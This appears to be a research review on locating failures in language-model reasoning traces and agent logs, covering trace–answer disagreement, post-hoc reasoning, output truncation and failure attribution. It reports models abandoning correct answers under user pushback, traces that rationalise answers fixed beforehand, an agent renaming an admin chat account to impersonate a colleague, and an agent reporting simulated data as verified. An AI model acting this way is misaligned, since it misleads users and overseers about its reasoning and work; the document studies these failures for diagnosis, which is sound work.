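Disagreement between a model's written trace and its answer is easier to observe than a value in a hidden state. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, produced this disagreement by asking models a short question and then challenging the answer eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, the question was where tonsil tissue is found. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B again reached C as the correct option in its trace but gave D in its reply.

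The researchers had Qwen3-32B itself read each trace and extract the conclusion without seeing the question or the correct answer. They then looked at the first turn in which a right answer became wrong. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for Qwen3-32B on two sets of 700 multiple-choice questions, with its separate reasoning switched on and off.

| Questions | Reasoning | Answers that became wrong | Reasoning still reached the right answer | Other cases |
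|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 179 | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 | 70 |

With reasoning on, the trace was still right in about half of the failures, compared with 13% to 15% with reasoning off. The share rose mainly because reasoning prevented other failures, which fell from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. Failures with a correct trace increased by only 8 to 11. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but these counts suggest a smaller effect.

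The labels mostly matched GPT-4o's reading of the same traces. Of 100 traces labelled as having correct reasoning but a wrong final answer, GPT-4o extracted the same option as the label from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed with the label on one. Evidence from other models is limited. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, but with only 17 changed answers.

The researchers also found that in 84% of the cases where Qwen3-32B's trace was right but its answer was wrong, the right letter had the highest probability immediately after the trace. Its average probability was 0.82. They suspect that attention to a wrong option suggested by the user overrides the right letter as the model writes the reply. Chance may also play a part, since random sampling picks a different letter 18% of the time when the right one has a probability of 0.82. Sampling several replies after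 the same trace would help to distinguish an unlucky draw from a consistent error.

Rewriting the answer to match the trace lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on MT-Consistency and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues explain that a trace written under pressure also contains the user's wrong option, which the new answer often repeats. The method also rewrites the answer whenever it disagrees with the trace, which does harm when the answer is right and the trace is wrong.

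### Answers settled before the trace

The main objection to locating failures by reading reasoning traces is that the answer may already have been fixed before the model wrote the trace. If so, the first invalid step in the trace did not cause the wrong answer, and an error that first appears in the final answer may have arisen earlier.

A reasoning trace can reveal little about its answer. In a counting study, Dai and Fan classified 697 traces that led to wrong counts. In 434 of them, the reported number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some described a counting method without doing any counting, some contradicted the answer, and some stated a number at the start and then confirmed it. Others were cut off, and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the 434 are not all final-answer errors. In another 55 cases, classified separately, the model's number never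 reached the reply.

Right answers had the same problem. One model stopped its tally at 93 and settled on 198, which was the correct count.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to look for the answer in the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning trace. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of short yes/no question. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance level. AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where a trace often improved accuracy most.

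On an easy question, the probe and the trace can reach the same answer independently, so prediction alone doesn't show that the trace had no effect. Cox and colleagues therefore steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. This often reversed correct answers, and in most combinations it did so far more often than equally large changes in random directions. Some steered traces contained a false premise, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others had true premises but a wrong conclusion. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

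The steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have changed the answer tokens directly. The steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the study. An early answer could also still change. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, but editing the trace to imply the opposite changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms.

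Reasoning models can also settle some choices early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from hidden states whether such models would call a tool, sometimes before the first reasoning token. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often justified the new decision in their reasoning traces. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models often gave the same answer after researchers shortened or corrupted their reasoning.

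An answer can also become fixed partway through the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that step shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. An invalid step after that point may have no effect on the answer.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave the right option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout a 15-step trace, while its written calculation reached a wrong speed. These probabilities were estimated with the logit lens and may reflect a preference for the letter B rather than knowledge of the solution.

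Errors in a trace can be harmless for other reasons. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but reached the right answer. Only two had a substantive flaw in the argument for that answer. In the other 22, the error was in a side branch or an additional claim, the model repaired it, or it did not change the result.

How far the objection applies depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that models often have the answer to easier general-knowledge questions from the start of the trace, but arrive at it during the reasoning on harder ones. Calculating a balance from an amendment and two payment records may be closer to the harder kind, but these experiments used short questions and did not test answers from long files.

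## Output truncation: answers cut off before they finish

A truncated output ends before the reasoning or the answer is complete. In the contract file, the trace might stop just before the subtraction, with every statement so far grounded. An agent cut off in the same way may never send its tool call. A truncated trace can also contain an earlier mistake. If the trace had already used the old price of 48,000, a longer output would probably have given the wrong answer, 25,500.

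### Kinds of truncation

The most familiar cause of truncation is the output limit, the largest number of tokens the software lets the model write. A model may reach this limit because the problem needs a long solution or because it keeps repeating the same passage. A model also sometimes stops too early because it produces the end-of-text token, which normally ends an output, in the middle of its reasoning.

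Software can also shorten the input before the model sees it. Only a log of the tokens the model received can rule this out, as with Xia's longest inputs. Long inputs leave less room for the output. A 260,000-token file in a 272,000-token window leaves 12,000 tokens for the trace and the answer.

Serving software usually records a stop reason for each output, and many reasoning models write a marker where the trace ends and the answer begins. Together, the stop reason and the marker show where an output was cut off.

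| Stop reason | End-of-reasoning marker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Missing | The limit cut off the trace |
| Output limit | Present | The limit cut off the answer |
| End-of-text token | Missing | The model stopped inside the trace, or wrote no separate trace |
| End-of-text token | Present | The output is formally complete |

An output that loops until it reaches the limit is recorded the same way as any other output that reaches it, so finding loops requires looking at the text. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, take the last 64 characters of a trace, find their nearest earlier occurrence and follow the repetition backwards. They count a loop if the repeated region covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. This method misses loops that repeat the same idea in different words.

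### Answers extracted from unfinished traces

When a trace is cut off before the model gives its answer, a scoring program may still extract one. For example, if the trace breaks off after "the payments come to 22,500", a program that takes the last number will report 22,500, and the truncation will look exactly like a final-answer error.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, had language models judge which of ten mathematics problems called for the same technique as a given problem. When GLM-5.2 wrote out its reasoning, 63.3% of its 2,000 replies broke off midway, yet the program still extracted a choice from them. Rashid and Kellis excluded all 2,000 replies.

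A scoring program can extract a correct answer from a truncated output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every output ended inside the reasoning trace, but the scoring program marked 8.4% of them as correct. A better extraction rule can fix a parsing error in a complete answer, but it can't fix these outputs because they contain no final answer.

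### Accuracy at different output limits

Verma also tested the same model without a separate trace on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, changing only the output limit.

| Output limit (tokens) | Outputs that reached the limit | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

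Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised accuracy by 40 points with the same model and problems. At 256 tokens, the percentage of outputs that reached the limit and the percentage counted as correct add up to more than 100%, so at least a tenth of the outputs were in both groups. Some of them may have stated the answer and then kept writing.

### Bounds on accuracy

A truncated output is missing information about correctness, because it doesn't show what the model would have answered. Suppose that c of n outputs finished with a correct answer and u reached the limit. If the finished answers would not change, accuracy with enough room lies within these bounds:

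c/n ≤ accuracy ≤ (c + u)/n

For example, if 60 of 100 outputs are correct, 15 are wrong and 25 reached the length limit, accuracy with enough room to finish would be between 60% and 85%. Dropping the truncated outputs gives 60/75 = 80%. That figure is right only if the model would have solved 20 of the 25 unfinished problems, the same rate as for the finished ones.

The assumption about finished answers is safest when the software always picks the highest-scoring token, as in Verma's tests, because raising the output limit should then leave finished answers unchanged. If the software samples tokens at random, a new run can change any answer, so the bounds describe the result of continuing the original outputs, not the score of a second run.

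The count c must include only finished outputs. In one condition of Rashid and Kellis's main experiment, a model finished 146 of 210 competition problems and reached the limit on the other 64. The grader also marked 146 answers as correct, but these were 144 finished answers and two truncated outputs that had stated the right value before the limit. The other two finished answers were wrong. Adding the 64 truncated outputs to the grader's 146 would count two outputs twice and give an upper bound of 100%. The correct bounds are 144/210 (68.6%) and 208/210 (99.0%).

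Bounds this wide can leave it unclear which of two models did better. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles in which a series of statements changes people's clothes, locations or recent meals, and the model must give one person's final state. Input and output together were limited to 32,768 tokens, and an output cut off by that limit counted as wrong. The table shows results for the longest puzzles, which had 250 statements. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

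| Model | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Bounds on accuracy | Accuracy without truncated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 266 | 52 | 32 | 76.0–85.1% | 83.6% |
| o3 | 236 | 88 | 24 | 67.8–74.7% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 240 | 16 | 26.9–31.4% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 10 | 268 | 20.6–97.1% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 280 | 14.3–94.3% | 71.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks below DeepSeek-R1 if truncated outputs count as wrong, and above GPT-5 if they are excluded. The bounds support neither ranking. Kaiser and colleagues identify puzzle length as the main constraint on these 2025 models. For DeepSeek-R1 this reflects real mistakes, since most of its finished answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 82% at 100 statements to 21% at 250, but its wrong finished answers also fell, from 15 to 10. Its accuracy fell because more of its outputs were truncated,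 which Kaiser and colleagues attribute to inefficient use of tokens.

Truncated outputs tend to come from harder problems, so dropping them usually makes a model look better than it is. Verma's figures show this on a small scale. At 512 tokens, about 40 outputs reached the limit. If none of them was scored as correct, accuracy on the rest was 94.9%, higher than the 93.18% measured at 1,024 tokens, where almost every output finished. Raising the limit added only 15 correct answers.

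### When more room would not help

The upper bound counts every truncated output as a possible success. This makes it too high when some outputs are stuck in loops, which may continue however high the limit is. If 20 of the 25 truncated outputs in the example above were in loops that never end, accuracy with a high enough limit would be at most 65%, not 85%.

Models often get stuck in loops when generating code. Twist and colleagues tested seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of programming tasks, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They call it overflow when the trace uses the whole limit and leaves no answer. Most models rarely overflowed on simple functions, but several models overflowed more than half the time on harder tasks. Some models also overflowed often on a task with very short answers, so long programs were not the only cause.

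The loop test found repetition in 94% of all overflowing traces, but in only 62% of those from OLMo3-7B. Length alone does not indicate a loop, since 99% of the traces that ran past 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer contained none.

The researchers also forced the models to answer by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker after a set number of tokens. The best setting raised the average accuracy of CodeReason-7B, a model trained for programming, by almost 20 points, so some of its unfinished traces probably contained enough reasoning for a correct program. This gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same test results. A forced answer is also based on partial reasoning, so it may differ from the answer the model would have given after finishing.

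A higher limit doesn't help a model that stops early. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) on chemistry questions and answers. The examples had no reasoning traces in one version and traces written by GPT-5-mini in another. The limit was again about 32,000 tokens.

| Training examples | Test questions | Unfinished traces | Reached the limit | Stopped early |
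|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without traces | Chemistry | 41.8% | 39.8% | 2.0% |
| Without traces | GSM8K | 55.1% | 0.4% | 54.7% |
| With traces | Chemistry | 77.7% | 12.1% | 65.6% |
| With traces | GSM8K | 78.9% | 0.0% | 78.9% |

After training without traces, the model answered 41.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly. Only 0.4% of the outputs reached the limit, so more room could raise accuracy to about 41.8% at most. Counting every unfinished trace in u, including those that stopped before the limit, would put the upper bound at 96.5%.

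Some of the outputs that stopped early may be complete solutions that lack only the closing marker. Olmo's prompt format opens the trace automatically, so a model that has learned to answer directly would write its answer inside the trace and then stop. This explanation fits the model trained with traces less well, because its training examples included the closing marker. Twist and colleagues do not claim that the unfinished text is wrong.

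### Truncation that differs between conditions

Truncation can also create a false difference between two experimental conditions. In a pilot for their main experiment, Rashid and Kellis tested whether showing a model a related problem helped it solve a new one. Truncation cut off 38.6% of answers without a related problem and 50% to 53% with one. A lower score with a related problem could therefore mean that the problem misled the model or only that fewer answers finished. With the most useful related problem, accuracy was 63.6% across all answers and 82.9% among complete ones. Rashid and Kellis discarded the pilot.

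In the main experiment, about 31% of the answers were truncated in every condition, and accuracy was 67% to 70% whether the model saw a useful problem, a misleading one or none. Rashid and Kellis then looked only at the 127 of 210 problems that the model finished in all three conditions, and accuracy on these was at least 97.6%. This comparison is fairer than dropping truncated answers separately in each condition, because it keeps the problems the same. But it leaves almost no room for improvement, and it can't show whether the useful problem would have helped with the other 83 problems.

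Truncation can also distort the comparison between a full input and oracle evidence. If distractor text makes traces longer, or a long file leaves less of the context window for output, more answers will be truncated with the full input. The lower score would look like a failure to select the right evidence. Reporting the truncation rate for each condition makes this problem visible.

### Truncation and the position of the first error

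Truncation also affects estimates of where errors occur. Let T be the position of the first invalid step in a trace, and suppose the trace breaks off after step C with no invalid step. A checker can then conclude only that T > C. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

Suppose a checker reads 100 traces. The first error falls within steps 1 to 10 in 20 of them. Another 30 break off after step 10 without an error. Of the remaining 50, 10 have their first error in steps 11 to 20, and 40 finish at step 20 without one. The estimated share of traces with an error by step 20 depends on how the 30 truncated traces count:

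- Dropping them gives 30/70, or 43%.
- Counting them as free of errors gives 30/100, or 30%.
- Using each trace for as long as it lasts gives 36%.

The third figure comes from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data. If r_j traces reach stage j without an earlier error and d_j of them have their first error there, the estimated share still free of errors after stage t is:

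S(t) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × … × (1 − d_t/r_t)

With steps 1 to 10 as the first stage and steps 11 to 20 as the second, the estimated share of traces that have not gone wrong by step 20 is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 0.64, which leaves 36% that have. The method assumes that the truncated traces would have gone wrong at the same rate as those that continued. If the truncated traces come from harder problems, 36% is too low. Without that assumption, the share that goes wrong lies anywhere between 30% and 60%.

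Dropping the truncated traces also raises the apparent share of errors in the first ten steps from 20% to 29%. In real data, dropping them can make errors look earlier than they are, because late errors occur only in long traces, which are the most likely to reach the limit.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, output limits became central to a dispute about whether reasoning models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested them on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and the researchers presented this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

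Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as co-author, that the test did not separate reasoning ability from output length. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At an assumed 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the Apple study's 64,000-token limit, but 13 disks need about 82,000, which does not. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the study's larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. When asked for a program that generates the moves, models succeeded with 15 disks. This success is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise.

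An output limit can't explain failures on puzzles whose full solution fits within it, so part of the original claim still holds. The Apple paper had also reported that traces became shorter on the hardest puzzles, even though the models had tokens left. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages and still found failures at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. However, the models solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of characters.

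## Failure before an external action

An agent can act on a wrong statement and change something outside its own text. Suppose it has to work out a customer's balance from the contract file and send the customer a payment request for that amount. The request can fail in four ways.

| What went wrong | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the evidence | It takes 48,000 as the price and requests 25,500 | A call that matches a wrong conclusion |
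| An argument of the call was wrong | It derives 29,500 and requests 92,500 | A call that contradicts a right conclusion |
| The agent never issued the action | It derives 29,500 and stops, or reports a request it never sent | No call |
| The tool or the test software failed | It requests 29,500, but the billing service crashes or the test marks the request as wrong | A correct call, then an error or a wrong verdict |

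A tester tells these cases apart by comparing the agent's last conclusion with the evidence, the call with that conclusion, and the result with the call.

### What changes once the call has run

A tool call is only text until the surrounding program executes it. Before then, replacing 92,500 with 29,500 removes the error. After execution, the customer has a request for the wrong amount, and correcting the trace doesn't withdraw it. Read-only calls, such as a file search, usually leave nothing to undo.

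*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory to the step before the mistake would not undo the name change.

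Repeating an action is also risky. Ordinary software often attaches an identifier to each request so the receiving service can ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so a retry may differ from the original and the identifier may not match. Retrying the payment request could then bill the customer twice.

### Misread evidence and wrong arguments

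*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that diagnose faults in online systems made of many small services. An engineer acts on the diagnosis, so the agents' errors come before the action. Two of the researchers classified 154 wrong diagnoses by one agent program run on two models. The table shows some of the most informative error types as percentages of each model's wrong diagnoses. One diagnosis can contain several types.

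| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Never checked the resources of a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Confused the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Dropped a source after a tool error or an empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

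Qwen more often failed to gather evidence, while Sonnet more often misread the evidence it had. The last row shows how a tool failure can lead to an agent error. After the tool failed, the agent continued without that source.

Lu and colleagues also added prompts and tools that made agents profile the available data and check their own conclusions. On a separate set of incidents, the share of runs that dropped a source fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. The share that confused the two sides of a call did not fall; it was 11.8% before the change and 13.6% after. Making an agent collect more evidence may therefore not help it read that evidence correctly.

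Wrong arguments are easy to miss when the tool accepts them. Wang and colleagues found agents that passed a placeholder, such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY, to a tool that then reported success. In a case from LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues told an agent to add results to an existing file without changing its column names. The agent's call wrote different column names, but the error began earlier, when the agent didn't open the file to check the existing ones.

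### Tracing one part of an action to its source

An agent's tool call can rest on several pieces of evidence. When an agent cancels a flight, the airline's rules may justify the cancellation while the reservation number comes from the customer's message, so there is no single answer to which earlier step caused the call. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, present a method that takes the log, the action and a specific question, such as "Where did this reservation number come from?", and ranks the earlier steps as possible sources.

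The method compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the part in question. For the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. A small open model reads the log and chooses between the two actions, labelled A and B. Its preference J is the score of the real action minus that of the alternative, averaged over both ways of assigning the labels. The method then computes how strongly J responds to each token i of the log:

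aᵢ = ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁

wᵢ = aᵢ · exp(rᵢ/τ)

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input, and rᵢ is the token's similarity to the question. A smaller τ gives that similarity more influence. A step's score is the sum of wᵢ over its tokens, divided by the square root of the number of tokens so that long steps don't score higher just because they are long.

On 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1, a combination of three such models ranked the right source first 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole log. Claude was slightly better at finding the steps between the source and the action.

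To check whether the ranking depended on the question, Liu and colleagues kept the log and action fixed and changed only the question. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the right source's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The average was 0.671 with the original question and 0.510 with a vague one. With a question about a different aspect of the action, the average was 0.355 when they scored the rankings against the original question's source and 0.695 against the new question's source.

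The small models did not choose the action, so their sensitivity to a step doesn't show that the acting model relied on it. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only to trace the visible history. Testing reliance would require changing the reservation number in the customer's message and rerunning the acting agent.

### Agents that stop too early

In one LOCA-bench task, the agent must find every product in a shop that meets certain criteria and save the list to a file. The agent fetched only the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. It left the file empty, although later pages contained matches.

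The agent first lost its grounding when it treated one page as the whole catalogue. It concluded that no product qualified, and an empty file would have been correct if that were true. The missing entries therefore followed from this conclusion, although they look like the result of an action the agent never issued. The failure would lie in the action itself if the agent had found the right products and then stopped without saving them.

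Zeng and colleagues give this case as an example and don't report how often it happens, but their overall results are consistent with it. As the information in the environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7% and GPT-5.2's fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising at about 96,000 tokens, even though there was more left to read.

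Telling models how much context space they had left helped some of them. With 128,000 tokens of information, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 21.3% to 33.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 10.7% to 4.0%, a difference of only five runs with 75 runs per condition.

### When the software fails

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs for software crashes and found that in 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built team, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those 26 runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of these 25 runs and another agent, usually the one that browses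 the web, in the other 21.

The labels may still be right, because an agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. Wang and colleagues never recorded the crash as the first fault in the runs they annotated in detail. But the crash ended each run, so nobody can tell from these logs whether the agent would have recovered.

Some annotation schemes separate outside failures from the agent's own errors. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels a step as neutral if the agent opens a valid web address and the page is missing. If the agent then keeps repeating a failed action without changing its approach, that counts as an error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the category "environment anomaly" when the agent's action was reasonable but the response was abnormal.

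### Restarting an agent from every stage of its run

Reading the log can show that a step was wrong, but not how much it reduced the agent's chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured that reduction by restarting coding agents from intermediate points of their failed runs. The agents had to fix bugs in real software projects, and they succeeded if their fixes passed the project's own tests.

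A rollout in a text-only task needs only the text of the prefix, but a coding agent also needs the files as they stood at that point. To restore those files, the researchers started a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, and reran the recorded commands in order. After each step they compared the output, the changed files and the command's return code with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. If anything else differed, they discarded the run. The procedure reproduced 74% of the runs they tried.

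The researchers saved a copy of the container every five steps up to step 50, every ten after that, and just before the end. To restart the agent, they gave it the restored files, the messages up to that point and whatever remained of its 100 steps. The containers had no network access, so the agent affected only files, which the researchers could restore, unlike a sent email.

The prefix value V(h_t) applies the continuation value defined earlier to an agent with history h_t after t steps, including its environment and remaining budget. The drop at step t is:

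Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. In this invented run, it is step 3:

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(h_t) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Δ_t | – | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The drops on a failed run add up to the initial chance of success, which is 0.50 here, so step 3 accounts for 70% of the loss. Shen and colleagues also define a point of no return as the first step from which the upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 0.15. For example, if 24 continuations from a point all fail, the limit is about 0.10.

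Testing every step equally would take a lot of compute, so the researchers ran eight continuations at each saved point, searched between neighbouring points where V fell by at least 0.25, and ran up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop they isolated. They smoothed the estimates so that V could never rise, which prevents random fluctuations from looking like drops but also hides real recoveries. They used an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

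### Where 47 failed runs went wrong

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B and succeeded in 68% of its attempts at 150 tasks. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because no step can lower the chance of success on a task that the agent always fails. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later.

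In one run, the agent searched for a piece of code at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Of the 32 continuations started before that step, 9 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it. The search changed no files, so only what the agent read and concluded could have caused the drop.

Reads made up 81% of decisive steps but also 75% of all steps, so this is little evidence that reading is unusually risky. Edits made up only 6% of decisive steps.

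The exact positions are uncertain. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the fitted curves, it recovered the decisive step exactly in 28% of repeats and to within three steps in 47%. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for as much as half of the loss, so several smaller drops were candidates for the decisive step. The shrinking budget added to the uncertainty. When the researchers rescreened ten runs with the full 100 steps, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its first position in only six. The tendency for runs to go wrong early is more reliable than any single location, and a smaller agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, had almost the same median (27%).

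### Where readers of the log place the blame

Shen and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models to read each log and mark the first mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator did the same for 30 of the failed runs. All of them also read ten successful runs without being told the outcome.

| Reader | Before the decisive step | At it | After it, before or at the point of no return | After the point of no return | No mistake found | Successful runs flagged |
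|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 of 10 |

The four OpenAI models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. They often picked edits, which made up 31% of their labels, but the agent has usually formed the wrong idea before it makes the edit that puts that idea into code.

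Some of this disagreement comes from the questions themselves. The first mistake may be harmless or later repaired, so it isn't necessarily the step with the largest loss, and flagging a mistake in a successful run isn't always a false alarm. Requiring an exact match is also a strict test, because the measured decisive step is often off by several steps.

In a more direct comparison, 66% of the four models' labels blamed a step where V did not fall. The researchers ran at least 16 continuations on each side of these steps, enough to reveal a large drop but not to rule out a small one. Labels after the point of no return could hardly show a drop, because V was already close to zero.

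The difference matters for deciding when to restart a failing agent. In a calculation based on the measured curves, restarting when a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the point a model labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models would also have interrupted successful runs. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

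### Error origins and the decisive step in Who&When

According to Qi and colleagues, Who&When defines a decisive error as a step in a failed run where the run would have succeeded if that step's action had been replaced with a correct one and everything afterwards had gone right. The goal is to find the earliest such step. Taken literally, this definition could select a harmless early slip, because the run would also succeed if that slip were corrected and everything afterwards went right. Annotators therefore have to judge which errors led to the failure.

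Errors that don't lead to failure are common. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, an average of about 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others.

Wang and colleagues looked instead for the error origin, the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the failure. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, without seeing the human labels. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through. The origin was the step that people had marked as decisive in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step that people marked had acted on it. When it was later, the agents had mostly repaired the error that people marked, and a different one had caused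 the failure. The researchers checked these 11 later cases by hand, but people had not yet checked a wider sample of Claude's records, so the differences don't establish which label is right.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41, although it was in their input. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

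No response in the 95 failed runs fully removed the error, which is almost inevitable because a run that fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored. In 92 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about damage that persists after a restart.

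Qi and colleagues report a different pattern in their own customer-service and coding runs. Critical errors often came in the middle or later, which they attribute to agents gathering information before they decide. Shen and colleagues' coding agents also began by gathering information, but they usually lost most of their chance of success during that stage. The two studies differ in both tasks and method, and people who read a log may place the error where the agent acts on a wrong idea.

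Locating the human-labelled step remains difficult even for recent models. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the whole log, it named the exact step in 47% of the automatically generated Who&When runs and 28% of the hand-built team's longer runs. Liu and colleagues' attribution method reached 24% and 16%, respectively. This beat earlier results with GPT-4o, but on the automatically generated runs those earlier results were below the 19% expected from choosing a step at random.

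### Step accuracy and first-error accuracy

Models are better at recognising wrong steps than at finding the first one. Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, agreed with those labels on 81.6% of steps. It picked the same first wrong step, or agreed that there was none, in 65.8% of runs.

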